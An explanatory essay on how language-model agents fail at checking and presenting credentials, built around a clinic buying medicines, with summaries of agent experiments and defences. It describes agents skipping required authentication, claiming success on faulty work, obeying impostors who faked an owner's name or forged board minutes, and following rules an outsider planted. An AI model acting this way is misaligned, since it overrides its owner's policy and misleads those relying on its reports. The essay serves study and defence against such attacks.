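# How language-model agents fail when they check and present credentials

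## What does an agent have to decide about a credential?

A credential is evidence that a party presents to show who it is or what it may do. Passports, degree certificates and trade licences are credentials, as are the passwords and access keys that programs use to log in to other programs. On the internet, ordinary program code does most of the checking, but AI agents may now do some of it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads incoming messages and chooses what to do next, including which other programs to run. An agent that buys supplies for a hospital will deal with the suppliers' agents. Each side may have to show credentials, check the other side's, and apply a trust policy, which is its owner's set of rules on which issuers, claims and dates to accept for each action.

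An agent can fail with credentials in four ways. It can be talked into accepting a credential it should reject, reveal credentials that nobody needs, apply the same policy differently from one week to the next, or omit the checks for whether a credential has expired or been withdrawn by its issuer. Researchers have seldom tested these failures on credentials, so much of the evidence comes from related subjects such as approvals, permissions and private data, and it does not always apply to credentials.

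### Issuer, holder and verifier

The usual vocabulary comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three main roles. The issuer creates and signs a credential, as a university does for its graduates. The holder keeps it and presents it to others. The verifier checks it before relying on it, as an employer might check an applicant's degree. When two agents ask each other for proof, each is holder and verifier in turn.

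A verifiable credential is a set of claims that an issuer has signed, so that others can check it without asking the issuer to vouch for it again. A claim is a single statement, such as the overview's example that a person called Pat is an alumnus of Example University. The issuer also includes its own identifier, the date from which the credential is valid, and often an end date and a pointer to where it records withdrawn credentials. The holder sends a verifier a presentation, which is a message that shows one or more credentials or parts of them.

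In most deployments, software acts for each of these roles. W3C's *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials* (2026) calls any such software, including a browser or digital wallet, an "agent", and calls the role whose authority it exercises the "principal". It warns of the confused deputy, a classic security problem in which a program takes direction from one party while using the authority of another. The document is a draft that W3C's Security Interest Group has endorsed but W3C as a whole has not. It covers people's credentials, especially government-issued ones, and does not discuss language models. The warning still applies to language-model agents, because a buying agent reads the seller's messages throughout the negotiation and spends the buyer's money.

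### Bearer secrets and verifiable credentials

A bearer secret is a password, key or token that works for anyone who holds it. A copy works as well as the original, and the system that receives it cannot tell them apart.

Agents already handle many credentials. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a group of identity specialists for the US standards institute NIST, reports that users across industries give agents their own passwords, access keys, tokens and session cookies. It compares this to giving another person your password. Members of the group had seen insurance companies whose agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the logs showed a person at work. They had also seen tokens that lasted four months stored for agents to use, although the group recommends lifetimes of minutes for most operations. These practitioners'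 observations include no counts, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

Unlike a bearer secret, which lets anyone who copies it use the access it grants, a verifiable credential can be copied without letting the copier pass as its holder. Someone who copies a company's trade licence learns what it contains but cannot pass as the company, provided that the verifier makes each presenter prove control of a private key that the copy does not include.

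The distinction has limits. In W3C's implementation guidance, a verifiable credential that names no subject is a bearer credential, which anyone who has it can use, like a concert ticket. Other credentials work in much the same way if the verifier never checks that the presenter controls the key. The holder's private key is itself a secret that confers power, so it stays in the wallet and is never included in a presentation. Leaking information can also be at least as serious as leaking a secret that confers power, because an owner can cancel an access key within minutes, but nobody can recall a personnel file that a stranger has read.

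### A clinic, a supplier and a medicines licence

The example throughout is a clinic that uses an agent to buy medicines. Before the agent orders from a new supplier, it needs proof that the supplier holds a wholesale medicines licence. The clinic's trust policy has one rule for this: accept only a licence from the national regulator that is unexpired and unrevoked when the agent places the order. A credential expires on the date the issuer writes into it. The issuer can also revoke, or withdraw, the credential before that date, and the revocation is recorded outside the credential.

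The supplier has an agent too, with five items in its store.

| Item | What it is | What a leak gives away | Does the clinic need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registration | Verifiable credential from the companies registry | Information, mostly public | No |
| Wholesale medicines licence | Verifiable credential from the national regulator | Information | Yes |
| Bank reference | Signed letter on the supplier's finances | Confidential business information | No |
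| Staff record | Names, addresses and qualifications of employees | Personal information about third parties | No |
| API key | Bearer secret for the supplier's ordering system | Power to act as the supplier in that system | No |

The licence expires on 31 December 2026, but the regulator revokes it on 1 December. Through November it passes every check. In December it fails only the revocation lookup, so a verifier that skips that lookup wrongly accepts it. From January it also fails the expiry check, so even that verifier rejects it.

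### Eight steps from message to order

Suppose that the supplier's agent has sent the licence. The clinic's side then has eight things to do before it can order.

1. Read the format. The verifier's software establishes what type of credential has arrived and whether the required fields are there. Under W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft of the standard that W3C adopted in May 2025, a credential that lacks a mandatory claim for its type fails, and the verifier ignores claims that do not belong to the type.

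2. Obtain the issuer's key. The licence names its issuer, and the verifier fetches that issuer's public key from a source it has reason to trust. It must not take the key from the presenter's word, because a forger could sign a false licence with a key of his own and send both. Many systems use decentralized identifiers here. A decentralized identifier is a name that a party creates for itself and that leads to a public document with its public keys; by using the matching private key, the party can prove that the name is its own.

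3. Check the signature. In one common method, the regulator's software first puts the content *m* into a standard form *N(m)*, which removes differences without meaning such as spaces and line breaks. It then computes a hash, *h = H(N(m))*, a short number that in practice changes whenever the content does, and signs *h* with the regulator's private key. The verifier takes the content it has received, computes the hash afresh, and uses the public key to test whether the signature belongs to that hash. If someone has changed 2026 to 2027 in the expiry date, the test fails.

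4. Check that the presenter controls the credential and that the presentation is fresh. The issuer can put the subject's public key into the credential. The verifier then sends a challenge, a random number that it uses only once, and the presenter signs it with the matching private key. An impostor who recorded last month's presentation cannot answer this month's number. W3C's threat model recommends such a number against replay, with the caution that it must tie the answer to the right parties and the right request.

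5. Compare the dates. The start of validity must not lie in the future or its end in the past. The clinic's policy fixes the moment that counts, which is the placing of the order, so a check at the start of a long negotiation does not satisfy it.

6. Look up revocation. No inspection of the licence can replace this step, since the file that the supplier holds on 2 December is identical, byte for byte, to the one it held on 30 November. The verifier has to consult the status record that the regulator publishes.

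7. Check that the issuer is trusted for this claim. The companies registry is a genuine public body with a genuine signature, and it has no standing to say who may sell medicines. W3C gives the homelier case of a restaurant franchise, which honours discount coupons because they come from its own headquarters. A newer W3C specification for "recognized entities", which Alkhraishi and colleagues summarise, lets an authority publish in machine-readable form which issuers it recognises for which type of credential.

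8. Match the claims to the action. The licence has to name the company that will deliver the goods, and it has to cover the goods. A licence for veterinary products, say, would pass all seven earlier steps and still be the wrong document. W3C files this under fitness for purpose.

A deterministic verifier, meaning ordinary program code that returns the same verdict for the same input, can do all of the first six steps, and only such a verifier can check the signature. Trust in the issuer requires judgment, but people can exercise it beforehand. Someone at the clinic decides to trust the national regulator and adds its identifier to a list, and after that, code only has to compare two strings. The OpenID Foundation's specialists place many of the current risks at this step, in improvised lists of trusted parties and unsigned descriptions of tools and services, rather than in weak encryption.

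Code can match the licence's claims to the order if both have a field for product categories. If the regulator has written a condition in prose ("not for supply to premises without refrigerated storage"), someone or something has to read it and decide whether it covers this clinic. A language model can help with this, and it may also have to judge, before any checking starts, whether the order needs a medicines licence at all.

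None of these steps shows the clinic whether the claims are true. If the regulator licensed a fraud, the licence will still verify. W3C lists confusing verifiability with truth first in its table of threats, and an agent can easily make this mistake when a tool reports only the word "valid".

That word is also ambiguous about dates and status. W3C separates verification, which concerns the credential itself, from validation, in which the verifier applies its own rules to a particular use, but its documents differ on what each covers. In the 2024 draft of the data model, W3C assigns the validity period to validation, because an expired credential may still serve some secondary purpose, and it discusses revocation status in the same appendix on validation. In the 2026 threat model, W3C defines verification as establishing that a credential is authentic and current, including a status check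 if status information exists. A tool built on the narrower 2024 definition can correctly report that the supplier's licence is verified on 10 December. W3C sets no conformance criteria for validation in the 2024 draft, so a developer has to check whether a "standards-compliant" tool compares dates or consults status records.

### Where the language model sits

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs a tool to check a signature. A tool is a separate program that runs when the model's text requests it, does a defined job, and returns a result for the model to read. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype built this way. External tools created and verified the signatures, while the model interpreted each message and passed the credential to a tool or to the other agent.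 Plain-English instructions to the model, rather than program code, set the order of the steps. The designers chose this partly because a model can evaluate claims in free text and partly because they wanted the procedure to adapt to circumstances.

In such a system, the licence arrives in a message from the supplier's agent. The model reads the message and may or may not recognise that it contains a credential that needs checking. If it does, it sends the credential to the verification tool, which returns a line of text such as "signature valid, status revoked". The model reads that line along with the clinic's policy, the supplier's messages and everything else in the conversation, then chooses the next action.

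The cryptography is sound throughout, but it protects the clinic only if the model asks for the right check and then acts on the answer. In conventional software, a programmer would write code that blocks the order if the status is "revoked". Unless someone has built a similar block around the agent, the model weighs "revoked" against the other text it receives, some of which the supplier's agent writes. The model can also either refuse or proceed when a check breaks off halfway, for example with the message "status service unavailable". The OpenID Foundation's specialists insist that systems must refuse when they cannot complete a check, which is called failing closed, rather than proceed, which is called failing open. They also warn against silently falling back on old keys.

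On the supplier's side, the model instead reads the clinic's request and decides what to send. A tool can sign the presentation correctly even when it contains information the supplier should not have shared.

### The four failures on the clinic's order

An agent can be talked into accepting a credential that its trust policy requires it to reject. On 10 December the clinic's agent runs every check, and the lookup returns "revoked". The supplier's agent replies that the regulator made a clerical error, that the correction will appear on Monday, and that two hospitals have already ordered on that basis. The clinic's agent places the order, although it has received no new evidence, only unsigned statements from the party that profits if it believes them. If the regulator had corrected the entry, a second lookup would have shown it. W3C's threat table has no entry for a verifier whose software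 can be persuaded to ignore a failed check; the closest entry is the confused deputy.

An agent over-discloses when it reveals a credential, or a claim in one, that the task does not require. Suppose the order came earlier, in early November, when the licence was still valid. The clinic's agent asks for "proof that you are authorised to supply medicines", and the supplier's agent, to be thorough, sends all five items. The clinic sees nothing wrong, because its order is lawfully filled by a licensed wholesaler. But the supplier has handed over its finances, its employees' addresses and a working key to its ordering system. Even the licence may contain more than the clinic needs to see. Selective disclosure lets a holder reveal some claims of a signed credential and keep the rest hidden. The verifier can also be at fault, and W3C counts it as a threat when a verifier requests or retains more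 than the transaction needs.

Policy drift is a change over time in how an agent applies a trust policy that has not itself changed. On 3 November the supplier's agent offers its company registration, and the clinic's agent refuses to order until it sees the medicines licence. Over the next three weeks several deliveries arrive on time. On 24 November the supplier's agent attaches only the company registration to a new offer, and the clinic's agent orders, although nobody has argued with it or edited the policy. The licence is valid that day, so the order does no harm, but the agent had no proof of that when it ordered. W3C describes a similar weakness in organisations that relax their controls because a relationship of trust already exists. An agent can also drift towards strictness by starting to refuse kinds of licence it used to accept. Detecting drift in either direction requires at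 least two decisions, because a single order shows only whether the agent followed the policy that day.

An agent can omit expiry and revocation checks even when it is under no pressure and no time has passed. On 15 December the clinic's agent receives the licence for a fresh order, has a tool check the signature, reads "31 December 2026" in the text, and buys without consulting the regulator's status record. The supplier's agent may have said nothing misleading, and its owner may not yet have opened the regulator's letter. An agent that attempts the lookup, gets no reply and orders anyway has failed open, with the same result. W3C recommends that software stop or restrict the interaction when a status check fails, but acknowledges that a secure failure can still deny service. A clinic whose agent cannot reach the regulator's server may go without its medicines that morning.

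In the clinic's accounts, the orders of 10 and 15 December look the same, since both were for medicines bought on a revoked licence. The log of tool calls shows that the agent looked up the licence on the 10th but overrode the result, and that it did no lookup on the 15th. Both failures can occur together, as when a supplier's agent says the clinic "already checked this last week" and the clinic's agent skips the lookup. A better status service would not have changed the first order, and even an agent immune to flattery could have placed the second.

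## What happened when language models ran a credential exchange by themselves?

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues at TU Berlin, who built the prototype, also report several hundred trial runs in a November 2025 paper. In these runs, language models had to take two agents through a whole credential exchange. Most of the errors only stopped the exchange. In one run, though, two agents skipped half of the authentication their instructions required, and one still issued the other a credential.

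### The set-up

The team built two security domains, which are groups of systems controlled by separate authorities, like the networks of two companies. They built one domain's agents with the software framework LangChain and the other's with AutoGen. Each agent had a decentralized identifier, and a shared ledger held the corresponding public keys. The team put plain-English instructions on the order of the steps in the system prompt, which a developer gives a model before a conversation starts.

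Within a domain, two agents first had to authenticate each other by exchanging credentials tied to their identifiers. One then issued a new credential to the other, a step the paper calls attestation. Across domains, the agents only had to authenticate each other, using credentials they already held. They exchanged messages over A2A, a protocol for communication between agents built on different systems.

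| Process | What the agents had to do | Runs per model | Runs with four models | Completion with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Authenticate each other and issue a credential, in LangChain | 100 | 400 | Low |
| II | Authenticate each other and issue a credential, in AutoGen | 100 | 400 | Nearly all runs |
| III | Authenticate each other across the two domains | 10 | 40 | Nearly all runs |

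The paper reports five models but names only four: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The fifth could be GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* presents alongside GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, or "five" could be a mistake.

Completion rates varied widely, and every model had room for improvement. The paper charts the rate for each model and process, but its discussion describes the rates only in words. The contrast between GPT-4.1's results in the two domains is the most informative, because the system prompts were largely identical. One reason the team gives for it is that the two frameworks supplied the model's tools in different ways. A buyer therefore cannot infer from a model's name, or from its record in one framework, how reliably it will run the same procedure in another.

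### How the exchanges broke down

Some agents obtained a piece of data, lost track of it, and then asked for it again incorrectly. Conventional software would have stored the data under a name and used that name to retrieve it. In the prototype, the data was only in the conversation, and the model had to find it there each time it needed it. The GPT-4.1 models, at least, probably didn't run out of room for the conversation, since OpenAI says they can take in up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) and these exchanges had only a few steps.

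Other agents completed the mutual authentication and then waited indefinitely for more data instead of going on to the attestation. A language model produces nothing until a program calls it with new input, so if two agents each wait for the other to send the next message, both stay silent until ordinary code intervenes, for example by enforcing a time limit.

Agents also disagreed about which step they had reached, so they sent messages out of order. Protocol software normally records the current step and rejects any message that does not belong to that step. Here each model worked out the step from its own view of the conversation, and nothing ensured that the two models agreed.

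In several cases the models damaged the credentials by leaving out required fields or misspelling attributes. Each credential was a file in JSON, a text format with named fields, and had to pass through a model several times on its way between agents and tools. Each time, the model wrote the text out again token by token, which added another chance of error. If, hypothetically, a model damaged 1% of its copies, about one credential in ten would be damaged after ten copies.

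The models did not cause every breakdown. The credentials referred to outside documents that define their fields, and verification failed when the software could not retrieve one of those documents.

When a reply did not fit the procedure, perhaps because an attribute was misspelled, agents sometimes urged the other side to try again, although the system prompt did not include this instruction. These retries may have helped some exchanges succeed, and they did no obvious harm to security, since a second copy had to pass the same signature check as the first. But they took time. Looking up identifiers and running the programs took less than 1% of the duration of an exchange, and calls to the models took most of the rest.

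### The run with a missing step

The team observed one security-critical case. During an attestation, the two agents agreed to authenticate in only one direction, against the policy in their system prompts, and the credential was then issued on that basis. No attacker was involved. The paper gives this same change as an example of how a procedure in a prompt can adapt to circumstances, although the policy in this run did not allow it.

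The danger depends on which direction of authentication the agents skipped, which the paper does not specify. An issuer that does not authenticate the receiving agent may give a credential to an impostor. A receiving agent that does not authenticate the issuer may show its own credentials to an impostor and accept a worthless credential in return. Both agents in the experiment were genuine, so the omission caused no harm.

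Damaging a credential is a much safer error than skipping an authentication step. When a model drops a field from a signed credential, the signature check fails, the exchange stops, and the owner loses time. When agents skip an authentication, no tool runs that could report a failure, and the exchange appears to finish normally. Here it produced a new credential with a genuine signature, so a later verifier that checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

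Skipping the lookup on 15 December let the clinic's order through, whereas a garbled expiry field in the medicines licence would only have delayed the delivery.

Signatures also miss some copying errors, because they protect only text that an issuer signed before the model handled it. If the agent that drafts a licence misspells the supplier's name and then has a tool sign the draft, every later signature check will still succeed.

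Stalled exchanges are also easier to count than skipped steps. A stall is obvious, but to find a skipped step, someone has to compare the run's log with the sequence the prompt required, and people have little reason to do this when the run ends with an issued credential. The evaluation does not describe a systematic search for skipped steps, so there may have been more than the one the team noticed.

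### What one incident in 800 runs can show

Only processes I and II included issuance, so the team saw one incident in 800 runs, or 0.125%. The true rate could be far from that. Suppose for the moment that every run has the same unknown probability *p* of such an omission, and that the runs are independent of one another. A standard 95% interval then has these two ends:

- The lower end is the rate at which 800 runs would contain at least one incident only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − (1 − *p*)^800 = 0.025 gives about 0.003%.
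- The upper end is the rate at which 800 runs would contain no more than one incident only 2.5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^800 + 800*p*(1 − *p*)^799 = 0.025 gives about 0.7%.

The upper end is more than two hundred times the lower. A purchasing group whose agents run 20 exchanges a day would have one omission every four years at the lower end and fifty a year at the upper end.

The total of 800 runs may also be the wrong denominator. Agents could not improperly issue a credential in runs that stalled before issuance, and GPT-4.1 had a low completion rate in LangChain. The paper also doesn't say which model was involved. If only one model in one framework has this tendency, the denominator should be that combination's 100 runs.

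| Runs in which the omission could have happened | 95% interval for one incident |
|---|---|
| 1,000, if there were five models | 0.003% to 0.6% |
| 800, with four models | 0.003% to 0.7% |
| 400, if half the runs stalled before issuance | 0.006% to 1.4% |
| 100, for one model in one framework | 0.03% to 5.4% |

Whether there were four models or five makes almost no difference. The last row does make a difference, but it probably exaggerates slightly, since its combination was chosen because the incident happened there.

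All these intervals assume independent runs, but the runs were not independent. The team repeated the same few procedures with the same prompts, and set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, to 0 to keep variation small. A hundred near-repetitions of one conversation give less information than a hundred different conversations. A common correction assumes that runs come in groups of *m*, with a correlation of *ρ* between any two runs in a group. Then *n* runs carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, which is a guess, the 800 runs carry about as much information as 73 independent ones.

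*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) studies the same problem in agents that carry out computer-aided design tasks. It counts silent failures, in which an agent claims success although its work is wrong. The model failed silently in 22 of 156 runs when it worked in a single pass, and in 5 of 156 when it had to measure the result before claiming success. Because the runs came from only 13 tasks, the study resampled whole tasks instead of single runs, which put the reduction in silent failures at between 3.8 and 19.2 percentage points. Treating all the runs as independent would have given a narrower range, roughly 5 to 17.

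### What a repetition would need

The agents in the TU Berlin evaluation had no reason to deceive each other. An adversary could keep trying until an omission happened. At a rate of 1 in 800, an adversary who made 800 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even without persuading the other agent of anything. The evaluation reports no test with a revoked credential, so it gives no rate for skipped revocation lookups.

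The models are also old. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1 as a major improvement on GPT-4o in following instructions, and it has since released stronger models. These would probably copy credentials more accurately and lose their place less often. It is harder to guess whether they would omit fewer steps, because an agent that seldom stalls reaches issuance more often and so has more chances to get there with a step missing. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2026. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues call the practical applicability of their design "at least questionable", partly because of the incident, and plan to use ordinary code to route credentials.

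If someone repeated the experiment with a newer model and saw no omissions, the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which for small *p* is close to 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). This upper bound is about 3% after 100 clean runs and about 1% after 300. To show that a new model omits a step less than once in 800 runs, a team would need about 2,400 clean runs.

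Even those runs would have to be independent. If they came in groups of 100 with the correlation assumed above, 2,400 clean runs would be equivalent to about 220 independent ones, and the bound would be roughly 1.4%. Varying the parties, the credentials and the wording of the requests would therefore improve such a test more than repeating the same run another thousand times.

Process III had only ten runs per model. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and ten runs can also mislead about common failures. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives results for an agent that used Llama-3.3-70B on a login task, which did not involve checking anyone's credentials. With the same code, the same prompt and a temperature of 0, the agent failed silently in 34 of 89 runs (38%), but the number of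 failures in sessions of ten runs ranged from one to six. A constant failure rate of 38% would produce about that much variation by chance. Someone who had seen only the best session would have estimated the rate at 10%. GPT-4.1's nearly perfect record across the two domains comes from a single batch of ten runs.

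## How can dialogue lead an agent to accept a credential it should reject?

The agents in the TU Berlin trials had nothing to gain by misleading each other, but a supplier that has lost its licence has a reason to mislead a clinic. Its agent can write to the clinic's agent as often as it likes. Although these messages cannot change the regulator's status record or make a forged signature verify, they can affect whether the clinic's agent places an order, because its model reads them as well as the tool's result before deciding.

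### One stream of text

A language model receives its owner's policy, the results of its tools and the other party's arguments as one sequence of tokens. Developers label the parts, and training teaches models to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing enforces this ranking the way an operating system enforces a file permission. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) concludes that such a model cannot reliably authenticate an instruction. A system prompt can name the agent's owner, but the model cannot verify that a message came from that person.

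Outside text can do harm in two ways, which Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, keep apart. The model may mistake the text for an instruction from its owner. Or it may recognise the text as an outsider's and still let it distort a judgment. To rule out the distortion, they require that

*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*

where *q* is the owner's request, *d* is the material the agent has to read, *δ* is added text that does not change the right answer, and *J* is the agent's decision. In the clinic's case, *q* includes the trust policy, and *d* includes the licence and the result of the revocation lookup. The remark that two hospitals have already ordered is a *δ*, so the agent should decide the same with it as without it. A second lookup that returns "valid" is not a *δ*, because it does change the right answer.

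To meet this requirement, an agent must let only some parts of the supplier's messages influence its decisions. It cannot ignore the messages entirely, because they also contain the prices and delivery dates.

### Authority without evidence

Suppose the clinic's agent receives a message on 10 December, under the chief pharmacist's name, approving the supplier despite the revocation. The policy may well give her that power, so the agent needs evidence that she wrote the message. It has only her name, a confident tone and some knowledge of the order. In most of the text a model learns from, people who write like that are who they claim to be.

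Shapira and colleagues saw the same impersonation fail and then succeed against one agent. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, a chat service (Discord) and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already turned this person away, it compared the account's permanent user ID with the earlier one and refused again. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, the agent relied on the name and the tone instead. It deleted its stored memory and instructions on request, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

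The user ID would have exposed the impostor in the second channel too, since it does not change with the display name. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. It also involved a chat account, not a signed credential. In the same study, an agent refused more than 14 variations of a cruder claim of authority, in which messages were made to look like administrator commands.

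Documents can make a false claim more convincing than a name does. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by Claudius, an agent built on the company's Claude models. A staff member told Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the shop's new chief executive, which was to be another agent. Claudius believed this without evidence and, after some further confusion, announced that a human employee had been elected to the post.

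Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try a similar shop in their newsroom. In an article that To Vima republished, the journalist Joanna Stern describes how a colleague showed Claudius a PDF "proving" that the business was a public-benefit corporation devoted to fun. The colleague added forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius told the chief-executive agent. The two agents discussed the board's decision and accepted it, and everything became free.

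Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. Anthropic told Stern that this version had fewer guardrails than the one its customers use. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs also suspected that the long message history had made the agent less likely to follow its rules.

The forged papers had no signature that anyone could check, so a clinic's agent that requires a signed licence would reject forgeries like these. The danger lies in the other documents sent with a credential. If a supplier's licence fails the revocation lookup, the supplier's agent can attach an unsigned letter on the regulator's letterhead, and that letter reaches the clinic's model without having failed any check.

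### Lighter procedures

A supplier's agent may argue about the procedure rather than the licence. It might propose that, for a small first order, the two sides exchange company registrations now and licences on delivery. Businesses often make such arrangements. The clinic's own procedure is also only text in a prompt, so the model has to choose between that procedure and the one the supplier's agent recommends. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from training to be helpful, which led it to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. In the TU Berlin trials, two agents settled on one-way authentication even though nobody pressed them to.

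A journalist told an earlier version of Claudius, which ran the newsroom shop on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that it was breaking a *Wall Street Journal* rule on disclosing someone's identity and had to stop charging for goods. Stern calls the rule clearly fake, but Claudius complied and set every price to zero.

An outsider can also supply rules and change them later. One of Shapira's colleagues persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. The agent's memory file kept a link to the document, which the colleague could still edit. He later added special days on which agents had to behave in certain ways, and a table of banned members. When he reminded the agent of the document, it tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. These rules did not involve credentials, but a clinic's agent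 that agreed to follow "shared purchasing guidelines" on a supplier's website would face the same risk, since the supplier could rewrite the licence requirement after the agent had approved it.

### A failed check with an explanation

On 10 December, the supplier's agent alleges a clerical error. This claim is consistent with the lookup result, "revoked", and only gives the model a reason not to act on it. The model can therefore believe both the tool and the supplier. Clerical errors and software faults are common, so the claim is plausible, and nothing in the conversation can refute it.

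Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, measured how well this kind of explanation works when an agent chooses between two software packages. In their example, the registry's data favoured the honest package, which had a release fourteen months more recent and 69 times as many weekly downloads. The rival's publisher added one false sentence to the rival's description, claiming that the honest package was frozen and that its recent releases were only security fixes to an old version. The sentence contained no instruction, but it offered a reason to discount the release dates that favoured the honest package.

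| What the researchers recorded | Model | Times the agent took the rival package |
|---|---|---|
| Choice stated in words | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 90 of 90 |
| Choice stated in words | gpt-oss:120b | 66 of 90 |
| Package named in the install command | gpt-oss:120b | 58 of 72 |
| Package named in the install command | claude-opus-5 | 43 of 72 |
| Package named in the install command | gpt-5.5 | 0 of 72 |

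Without the false sentence, the first two models never chose the rival in 180 trials. Newer models were not consistently safer. gpt-oss:120b's stated choice differed from its command in about a quarter of cases, so a test of credential checking should record both what the agent concluded about the licence and whether it placed the order.

The results do not apply directly to the clinic. A recent release is only indirect evidence that someone maintains a package, and the researchers chose false claims that the registry's data did not flatly contradict. A status of "revoked" answers the exact question in the clinic's policy, so a model may be less likely to accept an excuse for it. These experiments do not measure how much less likely.

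### An unknown issuer

A supplier without a valid licence from the national regulator might present one from a "Northern Medicines Authority", with a signature that verifies. The supplier's agent explains that the regulator handed wholesale licensing to regional bodies in the autumn. Governments do reorganise in this way, and the model checking the licence cannot rule it out from memory, because the change could have happened after its training data ends.

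A valid signature may even help the deception. In one test, Louck and colleagues attached a valid signature to the dishonest publisher's package. The false claim still worked in 69 of 72 cases, compared with 72 of 72 without the signature, a difference that chance could explain. In 36 of the 72 replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although the signature showed only who had published the package, not whether that publisher could speak for a competitor.

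They propose to check a speaker's entitlement, which they call standing, before anyone asks whether the claim is true. Let *s* be the party making the claim, *u* the party it is about, and *p* the kind of claim. The claim is admissible if

*s = u* or *s* ∈ *AUTHORITY(p)*

where *AUTHORITY(p)* is the set of parties entitled to make claims of that kind about others. Here *s* is the Northern Medicines Authority, *u* is the supplier, and *p* is permission to sell medicines wholesale. The clinic's policy puts only the national regulator in *AUTHORITY(p)*, so the claim fails, and the agent need not settle whether any reorganisation took place.

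The clinic would have to drop the condition *s = u* for licences. That condition reasonably lets package publishers describe their own products, but it would also let a supplier vouch for its own right to sell medicines.

### Instructions inside a credential

A model has to read a condition written in prose, such as the one about refrigerated storage, to apply it. The same field could also contain instructions addressed to the model. The signature check does not protect against this, because it establishes only that the text is what the issuer signed. A dishonest issuer could write such instructions, or an honest one could sign them unknowingly after copying a business description from the applicant's form into the licence.

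Shapira and colleagues tested an agent with instructions hidden in an image and in encoded text, and it recognised and refused both. Models can therefore often distinguish instructions in their data from those given by their owner, but they can fail to do so even without an attacker. Louck and colleagues used a model to find the offending sentence in a package description. The material included the task set for the shopping agent, and the model began to carry out that task. When they marked off the material and told the model not to treat the task as its own, it overcorrected and deleted the user's selection criterion in 6 of 28 removals. They fixed both faults by restructuring the input. This case did not involve credentials, but a model that reads licence conditions for a clinic does much the same job as theirs.

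### A verdict the model cannot overrule

All five routes end with the model deciding to order, so the most direct protection is to take that decision away from the model when a check has failed. The clinic's ordering tool can look up the verification result itself and refuse the order unless the check passed. Then, even if the supplier's agent convinces the model that the regulator made an error, the order won't go through.

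In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested a design like this in 4,200 simulated telephone calls to an electricity company. Fourteen voice agents each handled 100 tasks three times. Callers had to give an account number, a full name and one further detail, such as a postal code. Program code blocked every tool that could open an account until a verification tool found a match, and verification ended after three failed attempts. After a match, the tools took the account from the verification record and ignored any account number the model supplied, so an agent could not verify one customer and then open another's account.

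In 99.0% of the 3,635 calls that received a verdict, the agent neither used an account tool nor disclosed account details before verification. It made the required account changes correctly in only 54.8%. Code controlled access to the account, but the model had to choose the changes itself, so the gap fits the view that rules are better enforced in code. Making the right changes is also a harder task, however, so the two rates are only loosely comparable.

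The benchmark shows that agents rarely bypass a gate when nobody is trying to persuade them to, but the 99.0% doesn't measure how often they stop impostors. Meyer and colleagues describe no callers with false identities. Half the callers were angry, but they were customers with genuine accounts. An agent that never verified the caller could also pass, provided it did nothing else.

It also shows that code can enforce a lax rule as reliably as a strict one. The verification tool compared names with Soundex, a method that treats names as equal if they sound roughly alike. In standard Soundex, "Robert" and "Rupert" have the same code. Of the 4,200 calls, 1,027 passed verification only because of this leniency, which was meant to allow for speech recognition errors. The other two details still had to match. A clinic should compare issuers by exact identifier, because it doesn't receive the licence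 through speech recognition.

Having a second model supervise the first is a weaker safeguard. Claudius's financial decisions needed approval from Anthropic's chief-executive agent, which refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the two agents had the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

Even a licence check enforced in code covers only the orders that pass through it. If the agent can also order by email, a persuaded model can bypass the check. The supplier may also persuade the model that a product is a food supplement, so that the order never reaches the check. Qu and colleagues find the same gap in CaMeL, a defence that derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before outside text can influence it. They rate CaMeL as giving full protection against injected instructions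 and improper data flows, but none against distorted judgment. The clinic can narrow the gap by having the ordering tool classify goods from a product code in its own catalogue.

### A list the agent cannot edit

Code that compares a licence's issuer with a fixed list will reject one from the Northern Medicines Authority, whatever the supplier says about recent reforms. Each entry on the list should pair an issuer with the type of credential it may issue.

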